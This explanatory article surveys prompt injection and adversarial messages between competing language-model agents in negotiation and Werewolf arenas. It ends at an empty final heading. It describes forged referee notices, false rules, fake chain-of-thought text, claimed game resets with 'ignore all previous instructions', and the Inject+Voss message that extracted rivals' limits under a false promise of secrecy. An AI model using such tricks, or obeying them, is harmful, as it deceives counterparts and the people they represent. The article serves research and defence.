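# Adversarial messages and prompt injection between competing language-model agents

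## How can one agent's message become another agent's instruction?

A language-model agent is a language model, together with its instructions and any surrounding code, that acts on its own over several turns. Researchers and companies now set these agents against each other in arenas, where they play or negotiate and receive a score or rank for the outcome. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle opened a public arena, Game Arena, with chess and added the party game Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, described Werewolf as the platform's first team game played entirely in natural language.

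A chess player receives only a rival's moves, but a player in Werewolf or a negotiation receives sentences that the rival wrote. Those sentences can contain arguments, but they can also contain a command aimed at the model reading them or a forged notice from the referee. An adversarial message is any message that a player sends to a rival to make it act against its own interest by means other than a fair offer or a true argument.

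### One turn of a game

A program called the harness runs the game. The model keeps no information between calls, so the harness supplies everything about the game as text each time. This text is called the context, and it is all the model reads before producing its next output. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions and should take priority over the rest. The rules come next, followed by the history of the game so far and the rival's latest message.

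The model writes a reply. The harness searches the reply for a move (a price, a vote, an acceptance), records it, and copies the public part of the reply into the rival's context as the latest message. The rival then writes its own reply, and the process repeats.

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) describes one such harness in detail. The models it ranked, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now outdated, but the loop is still a clear example. A rules-based program called the Game Master assigns roles, tracks events, and keeps a memory of what each agent has observed, including private knowledge that comes with its role. At the end of every round, each agent also writes a summary of the debate, which goes into the same memory. Each kind of action has its own prompt template, which the harness fills with the agent's memories and the current state of the game. The speaking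 order is also decided through text: agents bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn, and the highest bidder speaks.

If an agent includes a rival's false claim about the rules in its summary, the claim can reappear in later rounds as the agent's own note, with no sign of where it came from.

Harnesses also have to handle replies with no usable move. Under *Rules for Agents*, the rule sheet of a Werewolf tournament called the AGI-thon, an agent has one minute to respond. After that, the moderator substitutes a random move or a blank response and penalises the agent. An agent therefore can't just wait when a message looks suspicious.

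### Message roles and who outranks whom

Developers try to mark who wrote what by giving current chat models their context in blocks labelled by role. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain the results of programs such as a web search.

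System instructions override developer instructions, which override user instructions. Tool results and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but none of the changes mentioned in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns this ranking.

None of these roles is designated for an opponent, so whoever writes the harness has to choose one for the rival's messages. OpenAI defines the user role as carrying what end users type, but also as a "catch-all" for other data that the model needs to see. A rival's message pasted into a user block as plain text formally has the same authority as a message from the person the agent serves, but it has none if the harness puts it in quotation marks or returns it as a tool result.

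Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines "principals" as the people and companies whose instructions its model Claude should give weight to, and explicitly lists an AI agent negotiating for someone else as a non-principal. Claude need not follow such an agent's instructions and may treat it with suspicion once it becomes adversarial. Claude should also treat instructions inside documents, search results and similar inputs as information rather than obey them. The document describes what a model should do, but how far models do it is an empirical question.

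### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party, written so that a model reading it treats it as an instruction. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a prompt contained an instruction for OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, and the passage contained an instruction to disregard that one and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain tricks. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, but later credited the term to a Twitter user, himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May that year.

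Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a program builds a database command by joining a visitor's input to a fixed string, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and have the database run it. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped language models could likewise take instructions and data in separate slots, but by April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

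The harness's labels and the text they mark reach the model as one continuous sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the model has to infer from the whole sequence what to do next. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels matter. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role labels, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then showed four open models real user messages under the tool label. The classifier gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool text, so the style of the messages had outweighed their label.

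In a second experiment, the researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the framing around the command, using 212 templates, some of which declared that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated it least user-like and 70% when rated most user-like. This relation held when the researchers controlled for the role that a template claimed, though a framing could also raise compliance in some other way. They tested four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work.

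Wording has large effects in other tests too. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried seven known styles of injection on an undefended agent that handled email, banking and travel tasks. Six styles each succeeded in 2–4% of attempts, and the seventh succeeded in 45%. The researchers also report that agents can often recognise an injection when asked about it, yet still act on it while doing a task.

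### What training on the ranking achieves

Developers train models to respect the ranking. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, give the rule an exact form. Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies and go down the roles in order of rank. Let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one reply, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

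Under this rule, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction whenever it can do so without breaking a higher one, and otherwise ignores it. If an arena puts a rival's message in the user role, the model is therefore supposed to follow the rival's instructions on any point the system prompt doesn't explicitly settle.

Guo and colleagues trained the behaviour by pairing high-ranking instructions that a short program can check (keep this PIN secret, answer only in a given format) with conflicting low-ranking messages. A second model wrote those messages, testing each draft on the model in training and revising it after every failure, so the attacks got harder as the defence improved. On GPT-5-Mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded, average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, though they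 still succeeded about one time in eight. The model's win rate in chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

Later models are still vulnerable. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could make 150 attempts. The figure dropped to 36% when the attacker used only "turn injection", which spoofs the structure of the conversation. The paper also reports a growing view among researchers that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it.

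### When the attacker is the opponent

Most of this research studies attacks on an assistant working for a user, rather than attacks between competing agents. The user asks the assistant to summarise a web page or sort some email, and a stranger has planted a command in the text it reads. Security researchers call this indirect injection, and use direct injection for cases where the user is the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis represent the context as a system prompt, a user message and a set of data segments. A well-behaved model follows the first two and does not obey commands in the data segments, though this is hard to guarantee.

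A rival's message fits this scheme badly. It counts as data because the rival has no right to give orders, but the agent's whole task is to respond to it, so it has to affect what the agent does. Requests to act are also normal in such messages. A buyer says "come down to 320" and a villager says "vote for Mason", and an agent that disregarded every imperative sentence would negotiate very badly. A summariser loses nothing by skipping the commands in a web page, but a player has to distinguish legitimate pressure from false claims of authority, which can appear in the same message and sometimes in the same sentence.

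The opponent also receives the victim's replies and can try again next turn, which the author of a planted web page usually cannot do. However, the victim's system prompt can warn it in advance that the opponent is trying to beat it.

### Two settings: bargaining and Werewolf

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of game. In a bargaining game, each side has a reservation value, the worst deal it should accept rather than walk away. Suppose a seller should accept no less than $300 for a camera and a buyer should pay no more than $400. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. A party's surplus is what it gains beyond its reservation value. At a price p, the seller's surplus is p − 300 and the buyer's is 400 − p, so the two always add up to $100 and the agents haggle over how to divide it. Arenas commonly score agents on surplus. Each side normally knows only its own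 reservation value, so it can benefit from discovering the other's.

In the version of the game Werewolf that Bailis and colleagues used, eight players receive secret roles: two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. The werewolves know each other, but the other players know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor picks one player to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. During the day everyone debates and votes on who to expel. The villagers' side wins when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they equal the other players in number. A moderator, which may be a simple program, announces deaths and results and speaks to players privately about their night actions.

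The outcome of this game depends almost entirely on which statements the players believe. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games in which nobody shared any information, and the villagers won 1.2% of them. When the Seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers trusted it blindly, the villagers won every time. Real players can't trust a self-proclaimed Seer, since a werewolf may make the same claim. The moderator is the only speaker everyone has good reason to believe, so a player could gain by forging its messages.

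### A seller and one false line

In the earlier camera example, the seller's system prompt tells its agent to get a good price and never go below $300. The buyer's agent offers $310 and remarks that the camera is four years old. The harness adds this message to the seller's context, and the seller's model points to the camera's condition and asks for $370. After a few more rounds they settle at $350, with $50 of surplus each.

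Now suppose the buyer sends the same $310 offer and remark, followed by a line formatted like a notice from the marketplace's software. The line states that the last round has ended and directs the seller's agent to accept the standing offer. As before, the harness copies the whole message to the seller's model. Only the line's position inside the buyer's message shows that the buyer wrote it, while its style suggests that the marketplace did. If the seller's model complies, the camera sells for $310, the seller's surplus falls from $50 to $10, and the buyer's rises from $50 to $90.

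No safeguard in the system prompt has failed. The price is above the seller's $300 minimum, so a check for deals below that minimum would not flag it, and the arena's records would show an ordinary sale by a weak negotiator. Accepting $310 doesn't clearly contradict "get a good price", so under the ranking rule a model that reads the line as a user instruction has reason to follow it.

Giving the line no authority would help only partly. A model could refuse all orders from the buyer and still treat the accompanying claim as true. If the last round really had ended, the seller would have to choose between $310 and no sale, and with a reservation value of $300, it should take the $310.

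## What kinds of adversarial message do competing agents send?

The forged line in the camera sale combined a false claim with an order, and a defence against one does little against the other. It therefore helps to sort adversarial messages by what the sender tries to change in the receiver: how much private information it gives away, its account of earlier events, its understanding of the rules, its idea of who is speaking, or its task. A different record would expose each kind of trick.

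Many of the examples below come from *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a program repeatedly rewrote one player's prompt and kept the versions that earned the most against a fixed opponent. The players split a sum of 100, bid in an auction, haggled over the price of renting an AI chip for a day, or jointly funded a project.

### Requests for private information

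A buyer who knows that the camera's seller will take $300 can offer $301 and refuse to go higher. The simplest way to learn the seller's lowest price is to ask. In the chip-rental game, the optimised buyer made low offers, promised to close at once, and asked for the seller's lowest price. This is ordinary haggling, and the seller can decline to answer. In the splitting game, the optimised player demanded its rival's minimum share as a single whole number, on the pretext that the protocol needed it to finalise the deal. This works if the rival believes that answering is a harmless part of the procedure.

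Developers train chat models to answer direct questions fully, which hurts them in a negotiation and plausibly explains the leaks, though none of these studies isolates the effect of training. The prompts in Wang and colleagues' games included only a light reminder that agents need not reveal private information. An agent could still catch the trick by checking its rules, which don't require it to disclose its reservation value.

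Agents in contests also send messages meant to make opponents reveal secrets. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an agent that did well in a negotiation competition run by MIT and used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their positions. *AGI-thon Werewolf Agent Team 5 Implementation* describes an agent for the game Werewolf, where players' roles are secret, that told werewolves to confess and kept a list of those that did.

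### False accounts of the past

The model keeps nothing between calls, so its only record of the past is the text the harness supplies, and a rival can add false history to that text. *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes an agent that referred to earlier conversations in which everyone had supposedly agreed to trust it, and that attributed accusations it had invented to other players. This works only if the receiver accepts the rival's version without checking it against the actual history.

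If the full transcript is in the context, the agent can see that the supposed agreement isn't there. If the harness supplies only a summary, the check is much weaker, because the summary might omit a real agreement.

A sender can also falsely accuse the receiver of a mistake. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled with a language model that was selling a car. When they accused it of an error it hadn't made, it tended to agree and often reasoned worse afterwards. In one extreme case it kept the car and gave the buyer a large sum of money. The model, now long out of date, accepted the correction politely, as its training encouraged, and then kept its later replies consistent with the error it had admitted.

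The most thorough forgery of this kind imitates the receiving model's own reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer and are supposed to rely on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues placed text in the style of this reasoning inside user messages that contained harmful requests. Against six OpenAI models, since superseded, this succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% for plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Absurd justifications for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as sensible ones. When the researchers reworded the forged text so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

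These tests concerned safety rules rather than games, but a rival's message also enters the model's context and could carry the same forgery. The model has only the text in its context, not the harness's record of which words the model produced.

### False rules and false scoring

An adversarial message can make a player lose without giving it a command, by supplying a false rule that the player then calculates from correctly. In Wang and colleagues' splitting game, two players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30, so a share u brings a surplus of u − 30. A player that refuses every offer gets 0. One message from the optimised player claimed that surplus was the total minus one's own share. By that formula, an offer of 25 is worth 100 − 25 = 75 to the receiver, but under the real rules it is worth 25 − 30 = −5, which is worse than no deal.

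Other messages invented rules or technical limits. In the auction, where the item was worth 30 to each bidder, a notice claimed that the software would reject any bid above 3. In the funding game, a player claimed that the system reliably recorded only the first contribution, so its partner should pay nearly everything at once. Nadkarni, Jiang and colleagues, who ran the AGI-thon in October 2024, describe a Werewolf agent that announced a fictional points system in which wolves gained by exposing themselves.

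An agent can check such a warning by rereading the real rules in its own prompt and redoing the sum. Models may skip this check because the warnings are believable. Harnesses have strict formats, and the software in Wang and colleagues' arena automatically rejected invalid offers in the splitting game. Following a false warning about the format also seems to do little harm, while ignoring a true one could lose the whole game.

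### Forged authority messages

The notice about the bidding limit was signed by a "proctor". Other messages in the same study were presented as coming from an auditor, a compliance office or the evaluation software. These messages work only if the receiver believes they came from someone other than the player who sent them. A false rule can sometimes work without that belief. One way to distinguish the two is to remove the claimed sender and see whether the message still gives the receiver a reason to act. The swapped formula would still give one, unlike an unexplained demand to accept 10 out of 100.

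Several of the forged notices claimed that a grader penalises long haggling. The agents were in fact being evaluated, and models are graded a great deal in training, so a notice about scores probably seems more natural to them than it would to a human negotiator.

The harness records who sent each message, so comparing that record with the claimed sender exposes the forgery. *Rules for Agents* also gave players the moderator's name and told them about its private channel. A model could use this information, but it may give more weight to a label inside the text. Ye and colleagues tested 212 framings of a command, about a quarter of which explicitly stated that the text came from the user. They ranked all 212 by how strongly the model's internal activations registered the command as user text, and the entire top 5% were framings that made this statement.

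### Direct commands and claimed resets

Some messages give the receiver a direct order, such as to ignore its pricing instructions and accept. The order works only if the receiver believes its rival is entitled to give it orders, or doesn't notice that the order comes from the rival. An opponent has no authority to override the system prompt, so the receiver should keep following it.

Many of these commands also dictate the form of the reply, such as one word or one number. A one-word reply leaves no room for a counteroffer. Under the ranking of instructions described earlier, a model that reads the message as user text should comply, since a request for a short reply doesn't conflict with the system prompt.

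An agent can also falsely claim that the game has restarted. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an agent that announced that the game had ended and a new one was starting. It told the others to ignore all previous instructions and threatened them if they didn't reply in a particular way. A model that would refuse an ordinary request to break its instructions may comply with a reset, because the message implies that those instructions have expired. The other agents could detect the false claim, since a real new game would begin with the moderator assigning new roles. All the AGI-thon agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best.

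### Ordinary bluffing and the unclear cases

A bluff is a lie about a fact that the game keeps hidden. Bluffs also count as adversarial messages because they are not true arguments, but players of these games expect them. Yui (2026) describes one from a set of 31,479 Werewolf games. An agent called Taylor, about to lose the vote, claimed to be the Doctor and listed the players it had protected each night. The list was consistent with every public event, including a death that Taylor explained by citing a rule against protecting the same player twice in a row. Only the real Doctor could have known that the list was false.

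Such lies are common. In 100 simulated games in *WOLF*, werewolf agents made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. *WOLF* sorts deception into omission, distortion, fabrication and misdirection. Lies work in bargaining too. In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller lied about its cost, and the buyer, which had no way to look up that cost, later repeated the false claim when explaining its decision.

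Lies about hidden facts differ from the messages described above mainly because only the lying player has a record of the truth. The rules, the transcript, the sender's identity and the state of the game are all recorded somewhere, even if the receiving model can't always see the record.

*PieArena* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions to a model that looks for lies in negotiation transcripts. The instructions separate bluffs, which are false statements about one's own limits, from false statements about the rules. A third category covers invented facts and people, such as a boss who has refused to approve the price. Inventing a boss is closer to bluffing than to forging an authority message, because the player is still speaking openly as itself. Sending a message that appeared to come from the boss would be forgery.

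The claim that a game has two Seers is harder to classify. A werewolf that says "I am the Seer" is bluffing. The Team 14 agent also claimed to be the Seer, but when the real Seer objected, it replied that there were two Seers and that they had verified each other. The game had only one, but the rules given to the agents described the Seer as "a special villager" without stating a number, so a careful reader would have found a strong hint against the claim but no direct contradiction. In another version, the agent falsely added that the moderator had made it a second Seer, though the players could check the moderator's announcements. The agent's developer conceded that "lying about the rules of the game is a form of jailbreak".

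In another mixed case, from Wang and colleagues' funding game, one player claimed to be a coordinator of matching grants with a budget capped at 20, then agreed to pay 40. The false budget was an ordinary bluff, but the game had no coordinator role.

### How published classifications compare

Security researchers usually sort injections by technique, meaning how the attacker words or disguises the text. The largest such list is in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read, such as emails, code and web pages. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of the attack. The other nine tested only one of these conditions. The researchers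 used language models to label the attempts, grouped the labels, and reduced them by hand to 27 strategies. The table matches some of these strategies to the five kinds of message.

| Kind of message | Closest strategies in the competition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request for private information | No close match | – |
| False account of the past | Fake chain of thought | 4.3% |
| | Fake user and assistant messages | 3.7% |
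| False rules or scoring | Rewards and punishments | 4.0% |
| | Redefining words | 1.9% |
| Forged authority message | Fake syntax and delimiters | 4.0% |
| | Fake system prompt | 3.6% |
| | Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4% |
| Direct command | Explicitly overriding the rules | 3.4% |

Fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, and emotional manipulation had the lowest, at 1.6%. The order in between means little, because 24 of the 27 strategies fell between 3.0% and 4.3%, and the average over all attempts was 3.2%. Each attempt also combined about four strategies, and some participants may have used a favourite one many times. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, so fake chain of thought may not rank first against models that reason before they act. Among successful attacks that were retried on all the models, ready-made tool commands, fake delimiters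 and fake conversation messages worked best, at around 30%, and fake chain of thought reached 27%.

Zhang (2025) studied a setting closer to bargaining, in which a customer tries to get an undeserved refund or discount. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) used 100 scripted messages from five families against five models. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also acted as judges. They scored each first reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. After adjusting for the model, the type of business and the judge, Zhang found these success rates:

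- Payload splitting, which divides a request into harmless-looking parts for the agent to combine, succeeded 26.2% of the time.
- High-pressure text added to the end of a message succeeded 19.3% of the time.
- Role play and disguised wording each succeeded 12.3% of the time.
- Explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded 10.2% of the time. Zhang calls this family "instruction manipulation" in the methods and "prompt leakage" in the results.

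The success rate depended more on the business being attacked than on the technique. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against an airline's support agent and about 2% of the time in a second-hand marketplace. Zhang's rates can't be compared directly with the competition's, which counted every trial attempt and usually required concealment. But in both studies, openly telling the agent to drop its rules worked less often than several less direct approaches.

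### Injections that stay close to the task

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies what the attacker asks for rather than the wording. Suppose a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An injection could tell the assistant to print an unrelated word, or to write the announcement with an 11 a.m. start. A model that rejects only obvious departures from its task might follow the second instruction, because the result is still an announcement.

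Gong and colleagues call this near-target prompt injection. Let y₀ be a legitimate response, D the set of incorrect or harmful responses, and d a measure of how much two responses differ. In their definition, the near targets are the responses y in D for which d(y, y₀) ≤ ε, for some small distance ε. In practice, instead of computing d, they asked a language model to alter a legitimate response while keeping most of it, then checked that the result was wrong or harmful.

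The tests covered seven recent models and allowed three attempts per task. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, injections with unrelated goals succeeded on 0.3–15.5% of tasks, depending on the model, and injections aimed at a slightly wrong answer succeeded on 9.6–51.3%. For agents using tools, the corresponding ranges were 0–6.3% and 7.5–43.4%. In one banking example, the user wanted a recurring payment of 50, and the injected instruction was to make it 51.

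Gong and colleagues don't claim that near-target attacks would work better for an attacker with a fixed goal. In the agent tests, the two kinds of attack had different criteria for success, and the near-target attacks could aim for any error. In a bargaining game, however, the attacker's goal is already close to the receiver's task. The seller's agent is supposed to accept a price at some point, and the buyer only wants it to accept a lower one.

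This is why many injections in arenas look more like hard bargaining than hacking. Wang and colleagues report that their optimised player relied mainly on urgency, procedural language and plausible constraints rather than on typical jailbreak wording. About half of the 21 groups of messages they list do include a forged notice or an invented official, but although the claimed sender was false, the requested moves were ordinary, such as accepting an offer or bidding low. If the camera's buyer told the seller's agent to email its owner's password, the request would stand out at once, whereas a request to accept $310 looks like normal bargaining.

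## How did an injecting agent fare in the MIT negotiation competition?

In February 2025, MIT researchers held an online competition in which each agent faced agents made by nearly 200 other people, whereas many of the messages described so far came from a program that tuned one player against a single fixed opponent. One competing agent, Inject+Voss, asked its rivals for their private limits and falsely promised to keep them secret. It finished second of 197 in the value it won for itself, but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on the other side.

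### How the competition worked

The competition had 278 participants from more than 40 countries. Each wrote an agent's prompt in ordinary language, without any code. The prompt had to work for either side of a negotiation, and the organisers warned participants not to fit it too closely to the practice scenarios.

According to *Advancing AI Negotiations*, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is now long out of date. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.20. Agents had followed their prompts more closely at low temperatures in pilot tests, so the researchers expected differences in the results to reflect the prompts.

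The harness gave each agent a single system prompt. The prompt began with an instruction to pretend to know nothing about negotiation and to base all behaviour on the advice that followed. It then gave the agent's role and the scenario details, followed by the participant's own text.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table, and entrants could revise their prompts after seeing how their agents had done. The final round had 197 agents, at least 24 of them from new entrants, and three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a tenancy and a job contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, so each agent had 392 negotiations per scenario. The final round had 115,836 negotiations and the preliminary round 64,262, for a total of 180,098. Some accounts give about 120,000, which matches the final round alone.

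The researchers found that an agent's rank settled after it had played about 200 negotiations, so luck in individual conversations explains little of why an agent ranked near the top.

### What the organisers scored

The first of four criteria was value claimed, which measures how much an agent gained for itself. In the chair sale, the seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could buy a similar one there for $120. These alternatives correspond to the reservation values in the earlier camera example. At a price p, the seller claims p − 40 and the buyer claims 120 − p, so a sale always divides $80 between them. Without a sale, both claim nothing.

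The tenancy and job contract negotiations each covered several terms, which mattered more to one side than to the other. The researchers assigned each possible agreement up to 3,500 points for each side, and gave each side 500 points if the talks failed. Because a good trade of concessions can raise both totals, they could also judge these two scenarios by value created, the sum of the two sides' points.

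Counterpart subjective value, the third criterion, is the other side's opinion of the negotiation. Psychologists measure it with an established questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, and satisfaction with the outcome and the process. In the competition, models filled in the questionnaire. To test whether their answers resemble people's, the researchers had a model read transcripts from an earlier study of human negotiators and answer in each person's place. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with the 228 ratings the people had given. The researchers call this strong, but the model's ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ones.

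The last criterion was efficiency, the number of messages needed to finish. A chair sale took about ten messages on average. The organisers gave prizes for single criteria as well as an overall ranking, so an agent could win on one criterion and still rank low overall.

### How Inject+Voss came about

Taivo Pungas, who wrote Inject+Voss, is an executive at Pactum, which sells automated negotiation software. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, he describes a long process of trial and error. He could only type into a text box, and found it hard even to make his agent send a message word for word. His text was a small part of a much larger prompt, which often overrode it. He also didn't know at the time that the harness passed each rival's messages to the model as user messages, with speaker labels.

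Two of Pungas's early ideas failed completely. He tried to convince rival agents that they had already offered a good price, and he tried to trigger behaviour they had learned in safety training. False claims about earlier events had worked elsewhere, as when people persuaded a car-selling model that it had made a mistake, but Pungas doesn't say why the first idea failed here. One possible reason is that the whole transcript of a short negotiation stays in the context, so the model can see that nobody offered that price.

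Two other approaches worked better. In what he calls the show-your-hand technique, the agent claimed to have lost its notes and asked the rival to repeat its offers. The answer usually came close to the rival's real limit, which the rival had never stated. In the other, the agent began with a reasonable price and then proposed steadily worse terms, adding absurd gifts such as bags of chips or a wedding invitation to keep the conversation going until the rival reached its minimum.

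Pungas also noticed that many negotiations failed because the agents never discussed some of the terms, and that a model that had disclosed what it would accept tended to stick to it.

His account of the scenarios differs a little from the researchers'. He lists a table, a tenancy and a consulting contract, and says the consulting contract decided the competition. In the paper, the table was part of the preliminary round, and all three scenarios of the final round counted. The consulting contract is probably the paper's job negotiation, since that was between a chief operating officer and a consultant.

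### The request, step by step

The prompt that Pungas submitted is short. It told the agent to do the following:

1. Ask the rival for an offer on all the terms, naming each one. If the rival makes no offer, state the best offer that the agent itself can make.
2. Send a fixed message, word for word. The message asks the rival to "remind" the agent of three offers: a first one, a second in case the first fails, and a best and final one. It claims that the answers "will not be visible to me" and asks for honesty.
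3. If the rival lists the three offers, accept the third.
4. If it doesn't, carry on negotiating. Answer every offer with "How am I supposed to do that?", never end the conversation, and accept only an offer that the rival has made five times in a row without changing it.

The question in step 4 comes from Chris Voss, who wrote a popular book on negotiation. It presses the other side for a better offer without naming a figure. Pungas and the researchers both describe the agent as using the question when a rival offered less than it had already disclosed, but in the prompt the question applies to any offer.

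The method worked perfectly in one published sale. A buyer's agent offered $100 for the chair, and Inject+Voss, as the seller, replied with Voss's question and the fixed message together. The buyer's agent then listed offers of $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted $120. The buyer could have bought a similar chair from the shop for the same price, so it gained nothing and the seller took the full $80. If the seller had accepted the opening offer, it would have gained $60 and the buyer $20. The sale took four messages.

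The seller asked the buyer to remind it of three offers, but the buyer had made only one. To fill in the form, the buyer worked out two more, and so told the seller what concessions it planned to make. The false promise about visibility gave the buyer a reason to be honest. In the terms used earlier, the message combines a request for private information with a false rule about the channel.

Whether the message forges anyone's authority is less clear. *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release on the published study, describes it as appearing to be a system instruction. Its layout does look like a form from the software, but it uses the words "me" and "your offers", as one negotiator would to another. The trick with the lost notes had also worked without any form or promise of secrecy, which suggests that much of the effect came from just asking.

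The harness probably made it more effective to ask a rival for its private information. Each model received its rival's messages in the user role, so under the ranking of instructions it had reason to comply unless the participant had written a rule against it. Some participants had written one. For example, the prompt for an agent named Therapist 2.0 included an order never to disclose its alternative or its limit. The organisers had also ordered agents without such a rule to forget everything about negotiation, which may have included the ordinary knowledge that a buyer shouldn't tell the seller its highest price. The researchers added that order to make agents follow their prompts more faithfully, and did not test its effect on disclosure.

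Walsh notes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT Sloan article, that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, but language models learn to follow instructions and may comply unless their developers prepare them for it.

### Second in value claimed, near the bottom in subjective value

*Advancing AI Negotiations* ranks Inject+Voss second in value claimed, but Pungas reports that he won first place in the competition's "Most Value Claimed" category. The organisers may have scored the prize differently from the later analysis, though neither account explains the difference.

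Rivals' ratings put the injecting agent in the bottom 12% of agents for counterpart subjective value. The researchers conclude that rivals found the negotiations deeply unsatisfactory, and they link this to earlier research on people, which found that exploitative tactics damage relationships. The low rating also ruined the agent's chance in the overall ranking, which weighed both the value an agent claimed and the other side's opinion of it.

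The overall winner was an agent called NegoMate. Its prompt told it to let the other side name a price first, and to prepare at length before each negotiation by writing out a chain of thought. This preparation had nine parts, beginning with the agent's role and objectives and ending with a strategy that set an opening position, a plan for concessions and a bottom line. The prompt also contained safeguards meant to hide these notes from the rival, because they included everything that Inject+Voss tried to extract.

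NegoMate earned more points than any other agent in the tenancy and job negotiations. It came second in counterpart subjective value and third in value created (99th percentile). In one published chair sale, NegoMate was the seller, refused an opening offer of $80 and closed at $100. It took $60 of the $80 surplus, three times the buyer's share but less than Inject+Voss took in its own published sale.

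NegoMate's record shows that an agent could win without injecting. The contrast with Inject+Voss seems to favour thorough preparation over trickery, and the MIT researchers largely read it that way, while also stressing that injection worked. But the two prompts differ in almost everything, so the results don't show how NegoMate would have done with an injected request added, or how Inject+Voss would have done with better preparation.

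### What the low rating measures

Judging by the paper's averages, counterpart subjective value seems to have depended mostly on whether the two sides reached a deal. Chair negotiations that ended in a sale were rated about 5.7 on average, and the ratings typically varied by only 0.15. The average over all chair negotiations was 4.96, and about 32% ended without a sale, so the failed negotiations must have averaged about 3.4.

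Price seems to have had little effect on ratings. Among completed sales, the value that an agent claimed typically varied by about $29, yet the ratings stayed almost constant. A buyer that paid $120 after disclosing its whole plan therefore probably gave nearly the same rating as one that paid $80. If so, Inject+Voss's bottom-12% place mainly suggests that the agent often failed to close deals, and is weak evidence of how rivals felt when the trick succeeded.

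The fourth step of its prompt makes this plausible. When a rival refused to fill in the form, the agent repeated one question and would accept only an offer the rival had made five times in a row. Many rivals would have given up. Others may have left because the request made them suspicious. The rating doesn't show how many left for each reason, and in their discussion the researchers give no deal rate for Inject+Voss that would help.

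An agent can rank high in value claimed even if many of its negotiations end without a deal. For example, an agent that took the full $80 from every chair sale it completed, but completed only 60% of them, would average 0.6 × 80 = $48, just below the field's best average of $49. An agent that always reached a deal and split the $80 evenly would average $40.

Value created also tracked the deal rate. In the job negotiation, completed deals gave the two sides about 4,290 points combined, typically varying by less than 90, while a failure gave them 500 each. The lowest deal rate in the field, 44%, therefore predicts an average of 0.44 × 4,290 + 0.56 × 1,000 ≈ 2,450 points, and the lowest actual average was 2,457. The highest deal rate, 84%, predicts about 3,760, and the highest actual average was 3,772.

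NegoMate's places on these two criteria thus largely show that it reached agreements. The study's main finding about style follows the same pattern. The researchers had GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, rate how warm and how dominant each prompt was. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned slightly fewer points per deal in the tenancy and job negotiations. Any composite score that includes such criteria penalises an agent for driving rivals away, whatever method it used.

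### How much the injection contributed

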